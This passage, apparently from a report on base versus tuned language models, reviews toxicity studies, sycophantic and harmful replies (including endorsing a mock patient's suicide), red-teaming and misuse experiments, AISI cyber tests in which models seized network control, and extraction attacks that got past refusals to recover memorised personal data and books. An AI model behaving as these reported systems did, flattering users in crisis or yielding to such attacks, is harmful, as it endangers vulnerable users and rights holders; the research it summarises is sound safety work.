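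*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) gives a more recent comparison of base and tuned models, although the models date from 2023 and 2024. On harmless prompts, the toxicity rate was 20.33% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 2.58% for the tuned version. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 21.67% and 4.67%. On toxic prompts, the rate for Llama was 98.75% before tuning and still 62.79% after it, and the rate for Mistral was 99.50% before and 79.26% after.

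The study is small, and its measure is loosely defined. Zhang and colleagues describe the rate as an average toxicity score, but they report 98.75% for a model whose expected maximum toxicity was 0.84, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The rate is more likely the share of prompts that led to toxic text. Still, the difference runs in the same direction as in the Llama 2 results, and it is large on harmless prompts.

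Toxicity tests can miss prejudice that contains no insult. A story in which every surgeon is a man would pass a toxicity filter, for example. Among documents in the Llama 2 pretraining data with third-person pronouns that can refer to people, about 51% contained "he" or its forms and 28% contained "she" or its forms. Meta warned that the model might therefore write "he" more often. Tuning may not help with this kind of bias. The 2026 hiring study mentioned earlier found that tuning amplified the role of race, gender and disability in models' decisions.

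### GPT-3 as a medical assistant

In 2020, the French health technology company Nabla tested GPT-3 on medical tasks using invented scenarios. No real patient used the system. *Doctor GPT-3*, by Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, mentions one safeguard, OpenAI's written guidance. The guidance described healthcare as high-stakes because people make life-or-death decisions with medical information, and it listed diagnosis as an unsupported use.

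The team first tested GPT-3 on office work. It could book an appointment, but after a few messages it overlooked the patient's 6 pm limit and offered 7 pm. It found the $10 charge for an X-ray in a four-page table of insurance benefits, but couldn't add the charges for several examinations. In the diagnostic tests, it ignored a girl's fever, mentioned a rash she didn't have, and missed a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). The Register's *Researchers made an OpenAI GPT-3 medical chatbot as an experiment* (2020) reports that GPT-3 advised stretching to one patient who was struggling to breathe.

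The best-known failure came in the test of emotional support, when a mock patient said they felt very bad and asked whether they should kill themselves. According to The Register, GPT-3 replied, "I think you should." It responded to another sad message with suggestions to take a walk, see a friend and recycle old gadgets. Riera and colleagues contrast this with Eliza, a 1966 chatbot whose fixed rules let its designers fully control what it could produce.

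They also found that GPT-3 could give opposite answers to the same question at a high temperature. At a temperature of zero, it gave the same answer each time, but that answer could still be wrong. Another worry was that GPT-3's wrong answers were fluent and came without references, so a tired doctor could easily mistake them for sound ones.

These are selected examples from a manual test, so we can't use them to estimate how often such replies occur. But they show that a medical setting and a sensible prompt were not enough to prevent an extremely harmful reply.

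### Three days of Galactica

Unlike Nabla's test, Meta's demo of Galactica was open to the public. Galactica was a language model for science whose training data included 48 million papers, and Meta advertised it as a tool for summarising literature, solving mathematical problems and writing encyclopedia articles. The demo went online in mid-November 2022, and about three days later, on 17 November, the team announced that it had paused it. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces the statement. The model itself remained available to researchers.

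Ross Taylor, who led the research, later wrote that the team had released a "demo of a base model without checks". His account, quoted in Willison (2023), also mentions four disclaimers about hallucinations (fluent but false statements). However, Taylor told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the demo had a filter that blocked certain words, which caused its own backlash because it caught harmless uses. The team had also raised the temperature to 0.7, which improved the prose but made the citations less accurate.

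Two researchers who tried the demo wrote in The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that the model used the right buzzwords from their fields but confused the details of related algorithms. The scientific style made the errors worse because only an expert could spot them. Other users reported that the model produced hate speech.

AI Weirdness, a blog about odd machine output, shows how a prompt could lead Galactica to make false claims. Given the start of a sentence about approved medical uses for Bigfoot's toenail clippings, the model completed it with leg ulcers, nerve pain and psoriasis. The blogger used a smaller public version of the model because Meta's demo was already offline. The model also failed on serious questions. When asked for the maximum output of a room-temperature microwave laser, it gave a figure about a billion times too high.

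*Galactica* (2022) reports that the model did better than its rivals on two standard tests, with substantially less toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts and better results on TruthfulQA. Doing better than other base models evidently didn't mean that it was ready for the public.

The lack of tuning doesn't fully explain the withdrawal, though. ChatGPT came out two weeks later, also produced confident falsehoods, and was a huge success. Taylor and Lambert consider the criticism of Galactica overblown, and Taylor doubts that RLHF would have saved it, given Meta's reputation at the time. In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, said that people had expected a finished product when Galactica was a research project. She said Meta took the demo down so that it wouldn't mislead people, and she regretted the lack of a guide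 to responsible use.

Taylor's team sensibly wanted to see what scientists would ask a base model, partly to gather material for later tuning. But a company can collect questions from a few hundred invited scientists without offering the model's answers to everyone.

### Rare faults and many users

Even if only 0.1% of replies are faulty, a service that produces 100 million replies a day will produce 100,000 faulty ones. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by late 2023, according to VentureBeat, so it would have reached 100 million replies a day if each user received an average of seven a week.

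Faults this rare are hard to find before launch. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance that 3,000 randomly chosen replies are all clean is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that checks 3,000 replies and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%, but it can't rule out tens of thousands of faults a day. Meta calls safety a "long-tail issue" for this reason, and had more than 350 people search for failures in Llama 2's chat models. Over several rounds, the average number of violating prompts each tester found per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the smallest model. At that final rate, a determined tester would still find one in a little over two hours.

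Some users also get more harmful output than others. *GLaM* reports that the toxicity of a continuation closely follows the toxicity of the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues found that models often repeat the kind of abuse in the prompt. If models carry over despair in the same way, people who write in distress will get more bad replies than other users, and those replies can hurt them most.

### Harms from tuned assistants

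Tuned assistants also cause harm, often by being too agreeable. In *The Assistant Axis*, a simulated user became convinced that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B was awakening and said relatives were worried. The model replied that the user wasn't losing touch with reality. In another test, a distressed user told Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that they wanted to leave the world behind, and the model endorsed the idea.

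The researchers attribute this to drift away from the assistant character. The models mostly stayed in character in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. On this view, the problem is that tuning doesn't keep the model in character reliably enough, and a base model has had no such tuning.

Tuning may also add to the problem directly. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares five tuned models with their base versions on multiple-choice questions that include misleading cues, such as a suggested answer. Qwen2.5-7B was the only base model that followed the cues about as often as the tuned models did. The instruction data in its pretraining may explain this, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

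The result suggests that flattery is not just a leftover from pretraining, although a one-letter answer to a quiz question is very different from a conversation with someone in crisis. Tuning does not explain all of it either. GPT-3 had no assistant training when it told Nabla's mock patient "I think you should", agreeing with a suggestion in the user's question.

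## Deliberate misuse when the model has no trained refusals

Nabla's mock patient got a harmful reply without looking for one, but someone who wants harmful output will keep rewording a request until it works. The usual argument against giving that person a base model is that it has learned from chemistry papers, exploit code and fraudsters' scripts, unless its developer removed them from the training text, and that pretraining did not train it to refuse requests. This means only something outside the model, such as a filter or a closed account, can stop them.

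The conclusion mostly holds for people who can send the model any text they like, but the reasoning overlooks that base models refuse some requests and that many of their answers would be useless to a criminal. It also overlooks that tuning adds skills as well as refusals, so the most dangerous version of a model is often a tuned one.

### Refusals that nobody trained

In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion) and the first Llama (7 billion). They wrote each instruction as one side of a dialogue and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions, compared with 90% for their tuned versions.

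A raw model can produce a refusal because a refusal is a likely continuation of the prompt. When someone in a text asks an assistant for help with a crime, the assistant often says no, and many forum users write that they can't help because they don't know how.

Other researchers objected that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 might not be pure base models. Qwen 1.5 may have had instruction data in its pretraining, as Qwen2 did, and Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Both models were also released after ChatGPT, so their training text may include its refusals. The first Llama's refusals are harder to explain this way. Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT came out, yet the model still refused about half of the instructions. Its refusals were also different in kind. They were short and blunt, and often stated that the model didn't understand or couldn't help.

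Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset that predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests in a similar check. So chatbot text in the training data can't be the whole explanation, though it probably raises the rate a good deal. The higher refusal rates of newer base models fit that pattern. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that when three recent base models were given 200 direct harmful requests, Qwen refused 97.5%, Llama 47.5% and Ministral 29.5%. The paper suggests that this is because developers now filter pretraining data for safety or add examples of safe behaviour to it.

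Even a model that refuses 97.5% of the time may stop refusing when the prompt changes. When the Pythia prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, the refusal rate rose from 13% to 100%. A prompt can lower the rate just as easily, because the model predicts what any character would write, including the many fictional characters with fewer scruples than an assistant.

The refusal rate also depends on how researchers generate the text. The 2024 test used greedy decoding, which shows only one response to each prompt. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 40% and every alternative has less, greedy decoding will pick it every time, while random sampling will start the response some other way in 60% of attempts. Someone who can resend a request is therefore more likely to get an answer than the refusal rate suggests.

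### Whether bad answers protect anyone

Well-designed prompts can weaken any protection that comes from a base model's tendency to repeat questions or drift off the subject, which it does with harmful and harmless questions alike. In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) put 240 harmful questions to five base models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The models averaged between 2.24 and 3.13 when asked plainly and between 3.80 and 4.30 with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. With those prompts, each model outscored a chat model from its own family that the researchers had tuned to be harmful.

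The averages combine five ratings (compliance, clarity, accuracy, depth and detail), so a clear and accurate refusal can still score well on several of them. With URIAL, the preamble of instructions and sample answers described earlier, the Llama 2 70B base model scored only 1.22 for compliance but 4.99 for both clarity and accuracy. Its average was 3.29, higher than the 3.13 it got when asked plainly, even though it complied much less.

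In the separate ratings, the five models scored between 3.05 and 3.93 for compliance when asked plainly, but only between 1.52 and 2.18 for detail. They usually complied but gave little that anyone could use. The special prompts raised detail to between 2.87 and 3.52, a real improvement but still only the middle of the scale. GPT-4 also judged the accuracy of the answers, and it can rate a plausible recipe highly even if the recipe doesn't work.

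It helps to separate willingness from quality:

P(usable answer) = P(model engages) × P(answer is usable | model engages)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model answers 70% of harmful requests and that 10% of those answers are good enough to use. Each attempt then has a 7% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one usable answer in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%.

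That only helps someone who can tell which answer is good. A programmer can run code and see within seconds whether it works. A beginner in a laboratory might need weeks to discover that an instruction was wrong, and might never find out which one. The raw model's clumsiness therefore gives some protection against beginners in fields where mistakes are slow to show, but very little against people who know the subject.

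### How well tuning holds up against attackers

With the URIAL preamble, Llama 2 70B refused most of Wang's harmful questions, so a company might use a similar preamble instead of training a base model to refuse. But anyone who can write the whole prompt could leave the preamble out. In a chat application, the company controls the preamble, but the user still writes the messages that follow it.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) tested almost exactly this case at Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They built four versions of an AI assistant, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), and hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make it behave badly in conversation. The workers didn't know which model they were talking to. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end of the conversation they rated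 their success from 0 to 4. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks.

| Version | Safety measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None, only one sample conversation to set the format | The baseline |
| Prompted | Fourteen sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | No harder to attack than the plain version |
| Filtered | The prompted model writes 16 replies, and a second model passes on the two it scores as least harmful | The hardest to attack by the workers' own ratings |
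| RLHF | Training to raise the second model's score | Less harmful replies as size increased, by that model's score |

The result for the prompted version is surprising because the same sample conversations had reduced toxicity in the team's earlier work, especially in the largest model. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that the fixed prompts of RealToxicityPrompts are less hostile than a person in conversation. A worker who gets a polite refusal can try another approach, while the benchmark's half-sentences stay the same whatever the model writes. For the same reason, URIAL's good results on a fixed set of harmful questions are weak evidence of how it would cope with a determined user.

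Filtering worked much better, but partly because the filtered model tended to give evasive replies, which can be harmless without being useful. Filtering also required the model to generate 16 replies for each turn. RLHF moves most of that computation to training, so the model generates only one.

The evidence that RLHF works better in larger models is weaker than it appears. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. The trend appeared only in the harm scores, which came from the second model, and the RLHF version had been trained to score well on that model. Reviewers who read a sample of the conversations also disagreed a lot about which attacks had succeeded. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

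The workers were not specialists, either. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure they could judge whether instructions for making a bomb would work, and no one tried to get attack code from the models. Some of the home addresses that workers extracted were made up. The experiment is therefore better evidence about abusive and unethical replies than about expert help with weapons or hacking. Tuning didn't fully prevent abusive replies, since Anthropic's own staff could get offensive text from the RLHF version by asking it to play a malevolent character.

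The gaps can be much larger in models whose developers put less effort into refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official tuned model, complied with about 70% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful requests. These figures suggest that it complies more often than the recent Qwen base model that refused 97.5%, but the comparison is loose because the two tests used different requests.

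### Why a helpful-only model can be worse

Assistant training changes both factors in the formula above. It makes the model less likely to engage with a harmful request, but it also makes the model's answers much better when it does. To use invented numbers again, suppose an assistant engages with 2% of harmful requests and 60% of its answers are usable. Its success rate is 1.2%, well below the base model's 7%. A helpful-only version of the same assistant engages every time and its answers are just as good, so its success rate is 60%.

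The difference between a helpful-only model and a base model is probably greatest for long tasks, where a model has to plan, use tools and recover from its own mistakes. A helpful-only model keeps these abilities, which developers train after pretraining, largely with reinforcement learning. A base model has not had that training.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built with strong security and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. AISI gave each model a computer on the network but no login credentials, and the model had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI reported that both OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

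Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost only $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

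AISI ran these tuned models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. In an account of another cyber test, AISI explains that it has the providers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure the most a model can do. The Astra results are therefore much closer to evidence about helpful-only models than about base models.

A base model would be badly suited to this kind of work. If it invents the output of its commands, as Mistral 7B did in the terminal session described earlier, it will plan its next step around machines that don't exist. Software could stop the model after each command and insert the real output, but the model would still have to keep noticing what had failed and changing its approach for hours.

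AISI's test did not include a base model, so it can't show how much of the skill came from pretraining. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks attack skills are increasingly a by-product of general progress in areas such as autonomy and programming. Developers work on autonomy most directly in post-training.

The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no human team was defending the network and a router error gave the models better access than AISI intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It nevertheless described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A larger budget or a skilled person steering the model could well improve on them.

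### What beginners got from AI in a laboratory

A common objection to the misuse argument is that the dangerous information is already online. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI adds to it. All 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were given internet access. A random half also got the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus.

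The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. There were also signs of a modest benefit. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That range includes no benefit at all, but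 it makes a tenfold increase very unlikely.

The models' help may have been limited partly because they often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a beginner had no way to spot. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to learn a hand technique by watching someone do it.

All of these models were tuned assistants. A base model of the same generation would probably have helped the participants less, since they would have had to learn to write few-shot prompts as well as laboratory techniques such as pipetting. The trial doesn't set an upper limit on how much help the much stronger models of late 2026 could give, or on how much a model could help people who already have laboratory training.

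It also does not conflict with AISI's results. The Astra models worked alone on a task done entirely on computers, where a failed step usually produces an error message immediately. The people in the trial had to carry out every step by hand and could wait days to learn that one had failed.

### What criminals have used

There is little evidence that criminals choose base models. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied 212 criminal AI services and projects from 2023 and found that they mainly either ran on "uncensored" open models or used prompts that got round the safeguards of commercial assistants. Two of the services, BadGPT and XXXGPT, ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The study lists "Davinci-002" as the model behind another, WolfGPT, but this could mean either OpenAI's base model of that name or text-davinci-002, a tuned model.

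WormGPT, which its seller advertised in 2023 for "all sorts of illegal stuff", is the best-known possible exception. Its developer told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had used GPT-J 6B, an open base model, since its launch, but he wouldn't discuss where its models came from. Lin, Liao and colleagues couldn't check his account because they paid for WormGPT and never received access. The developer also credited a very large dataset, which may mean that he had trained the model further and his customers weren't using a raw base model. He claimed to have about 200 customers and told Krebs that WormGPT was no different from "any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks".

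## Private and copyrighted text that the model can repeat

A base model can cause legal trouble by repeating its training text. Language models sometimes reproduce passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation, and those passages can include a stranger's phone number or a chapter of a copyrighted novel. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the ideal way to minimise the pretraining loss would be to memorise which token follows every stretch of text in the training data. No model has the capacity to do this for all of its data, but models do it for some passages, especially those that appear many times.

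### How likely a model is to repeat a passage

Someone can recover a passage from a base model by typing the passage's opening words and letting the model continue, which is the task that pretraining teaches. A chat product makes this harder. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) explains that the chat template puts a marker for the assistant's turn after the user's text, so the model starts a reply instead of finishing the user's sentence. The user can still ask for a continuation, but the assistant may comment on the text or decline. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the start of a sentence it had memorised about the BBC's staff numbers, it replied that the information was incomplete.

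Suppose someone types the first a tokens of a passage and hopes to get back the next k. The extraction probability p is the chance that the model produces all k tokens exactly:

p = p(xₐ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₐ) × p(xₐ₊₂ | x₁, …, xₐ₊₁) × … × p(xₐ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₐ₊ₖ₋₁)

The probability p that a model repeats a continuation exactly is the product of the probabilities it gives each token. Pretraining is designed to maximize these probabilities for the training text. Researchers usually test continuations of 50 tokens, or about 38 words. If each token has a probability of 0.98, p is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If each probability is 0.90, p is only about 0.005.

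But people can try more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one exact copy in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has about a 0.5% chance of success, it takes about 135 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once, but if each has a 36% chance, two attempts are enough for a better than even chance.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) found that older tests, which made a single attempt with greedy decoding, missed some memorised text. In one example, Pythia 12B's most probable token matched the original 36 times in a row, but the correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding never produced the passage. Random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens produced it 16.2% of the time.

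An exact match of 50 tokens is very unlikely to be a coincidence. In the decoding experiment described earlier, GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 12.38 on human text. For a passage with that perplexity, the chance of matching 50 tokens is 12.38⁻⁵⁰, or about 1 in 4 × 10⁵⁴. Newer models predict text better, so the chance would be higher, but still tiny unless the passage was a list or a stock phrase.

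### Personal details from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues tested for memorised text in the largest GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on public web pages. They generated 600,000 samples, picked 1,800 that looked likely to contain memorised text, and searched for them online. They confirmed 604 different memorised passages with OpenAI's help. Of these, 46 contained the names of people who weren't in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals.

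The researchers had picked the most suspicious samples, so the figure of a third doesn't apply to GPT-2's output as a whole. More worryingly, the model had memorised some strings that appeared in only one training document, and larger versions of GPT-2 memorised more than smaller ones. Memorised text can also appear when nobody is looking for it. The team found at least one memorised passage among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to show what GPT-3 could do.

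Three years later, Nasr and colleagues measured the share of each model's output that belonged to copied runs of at least 50 tokens. They checked the output against nine terabytes of web text, so they would have missed copies from other sources. The share was 0.789% for the 65-billion-parameter Llama and 0.515% for Mistral 7B, both base models. It was 0.852% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model with instruction tuning but no training for conversation, and only 0.02% for gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model they tested as ChatGPT.

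The researchers found a type of prompt that got around ChatGPT's tuning, which had seemed to stop the model from repeating its training data. The prompt made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce ordinary web text, as a base model would. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training data, the longest of them over 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 of the outputs and found that 16.9% contained memorised personal information. They told OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The prompt didn't work on any other commercial model they tried.

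Their follow-up test is more informative about tuning. They took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced and gave models each passage without its last 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them exactly, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75%. The passages came from ChatGPT's own output, so it must have stored the text, yet it rarely completed them when prompted in the normal way.

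The comparison is imperfect because neither model was a base model and OpenAI probably tuned them on different data. But the model closer to a base model reproduced more than twenty times as many passages. Nasr and colleagues also point out that outsiders could have audited the original base model for privacy much more easily if OpenAI had made it available.

### Whole books

Copyright disputes concern particular works, so an average across all the training data can mislead. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers used for training. They tested only completion models, because the method suits models that continue text. At every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens of the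 text and computed the probability that it would continue with the exact 50 that follow.

The table shows how much of two novels the researchers could extract this way, with separate figures for continuations with an extraction probability of at least 1% and at least 50%. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% or more | The same, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | The same, 50% or more |
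|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*, and it reproduced nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book when given just the first few words of the first chapter. However, only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable, and most models had memorised little of most books. To check that they weren't counting lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after Llama's training. In one of these novels, no continuation had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and well-known quotations.

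Tuned commercial assistants can also reproduce whole books, but getting them to do so usually takes more effort. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover thirteen books from four of these assistants, supplying only a short opening from each book (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, getting past the refusal took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

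The researchers counted only near-exact runs of at least 100 words. By that measure, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini, 70.3% from Grok and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Each figure comes from the best run for that model, and the settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

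These models are now well out of date. Ahmed and colleagues noticed in late November 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application, but their procedure still worked on some of the systems in December.

### Why tuning hides text without removing it

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) showed in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further training on other text can make models repeat copyrighted books again, which suggests that tuning had not erased the books. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further on a creative-writing task, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books excluded from this training. The test prompts described the plot but didn't quote the book.

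Before the extra training, the longest run of words that GPT-4o copied was 26. Afterwards, the models reproduced as much as 85–90% of some books, including single runs of more than 460 words. The percentages are somewhat inflated because they count any match of five words or more, added up over 100 attempts at each excerpt. GPT-4o averaged 7.36% on this measure even before the extra training. The long runs are much stronger evidence of copying, because 460 consecutive words would not match a novel by chance.

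After training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced text by more than 30 other authors. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, but machine-written stories had almost no effect. The task was the same in each case, so learning to follow a new kind of instruction does not by itself explain the difference. The team concludes that training on text like that in the pretraining data restores a model's access to what it has already stored. This explanation is less certain than the main result because they ran the comparison with Woolf and the machine-written stories on only one book, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. In a separate project, gpt-oss-20b-base, an OpenAI assistant that a researcher had retrained to act like a base model, reproduced three of six book excerpts.

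Models can forget text they were trained on, but probably only after much more training than it takes to turn them into assistants. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues added passages to the pretraining data of small models (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) and controlled how often and when each passage appeared. Passages were easier to recover if they made up a larger share of the training data, and could fade if they appeared only early in training. The timing experiments used 100 billion tokens, so passages added only in the first quarter were followed by at least 75 billion tokens of further training. Instruction tuning usually uses far less text.

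Hiding memorised text is still useful to a company. Under ordinary prompts, ChatGPT repeated about one fortieth as much memorised text as a related model with less tuning, and most customers never try to bypass the tuning. A company that serves the base model loses this protection for every user. It also loses much of it if it lets customers train its assistant further or publishes the weights.

### What courts have decided about copyright

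Cooper and colleagues separate three questions that come up in these cases: whether a developer may train on protected works without permission, whether a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy of it, and whether the model's output infringes copyright.

American cases have mostly concerned fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. In 2025, the courts in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* held that training can be fair use, with limits. Both judges noted that the authors who sued hadn't shown that the models reproduced substantial parts of their books. The US Copyright Office wrote in May 2025 that a developer's fair use defence is stronger if safeguards stop the model from reproducing copyrighted text.

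Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, who include a copyright scholar, argue that weak safeguards could count against a developer. They cite the Google Books case, in which judges accepted Google's scanning of whole books partly because Google kept the full copies secure. On this reasoning, a company that relies on fair use has good reason not to offer raw completions, because it would be giving up a safeguard it might need to show a court.

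In the best-known American case, which is still open, The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, partly because ChatGPT had sometimes reproduced its articles word for word. The US Justice Department sided with OpenAI on fair use in September 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the court in October that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. At that rate, a billion chats would contain about 1,200 verbatim outputs.

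That figure is one party's evidence and comes from chats, so we can infer little from it about what a base model would produce. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling and were by then asserting rights in 10.8 million works.

A German court went much further in a case that GEMA, which manages music rights for songwriters and composers, brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that both sides agreed OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. A simple request for a song's lyrics could make ChatGPT reproduce large parts of them almost unchanged. On 11 November 2025, the Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that memorised lyrics in a model's parameters are a reproduction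 under copyright law, even if the parameters store them only as numerical probabilities, and that ChatGPT's answers also infringed copyright.

OpenAI had relied on an EU exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the judges held that this exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model. They also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the output. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* notes that the judges accepted that removing text from a trained model is difficult, but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringement. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the order covers both reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

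OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court (MME, 2026). Its main objection is that models learn statistical patterns and don't store copies that someone can simply call up (Deutschlandfunk, *Rechtsstreit*, 2026). This fairly describes how models treat most books, but it is much less convincing for a work that a model can reproduce from its first few words, or for lyrics that ChatGPT gave to anyone who asked.

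The same Munich court ruled against the American music generator Suno in July 2026 and ordered it to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The judges again treated memorisation as copying. They compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores only an approximation of the original (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). After examining American fair use law at length, they also found that Suno's training in the United States infringed copyright.

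In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion, England's High Court took the opposite view, finding that the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". Because copyright claims are tied to particular countries, a developer that trains a model in the United States may avoid claims elsewhere unless the model contains copies, in which case rights holders could sue wherever the developer offers it.

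Publishing a model's weights is especially risky when the model can repeat copyrighted text. Cooper and colleagues note that a developer who publishes weights also shares any copies of copyrighted works inside them, so a fair use defence of its internal training may not cover the release. American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include a model, but a company can't recall published weights.

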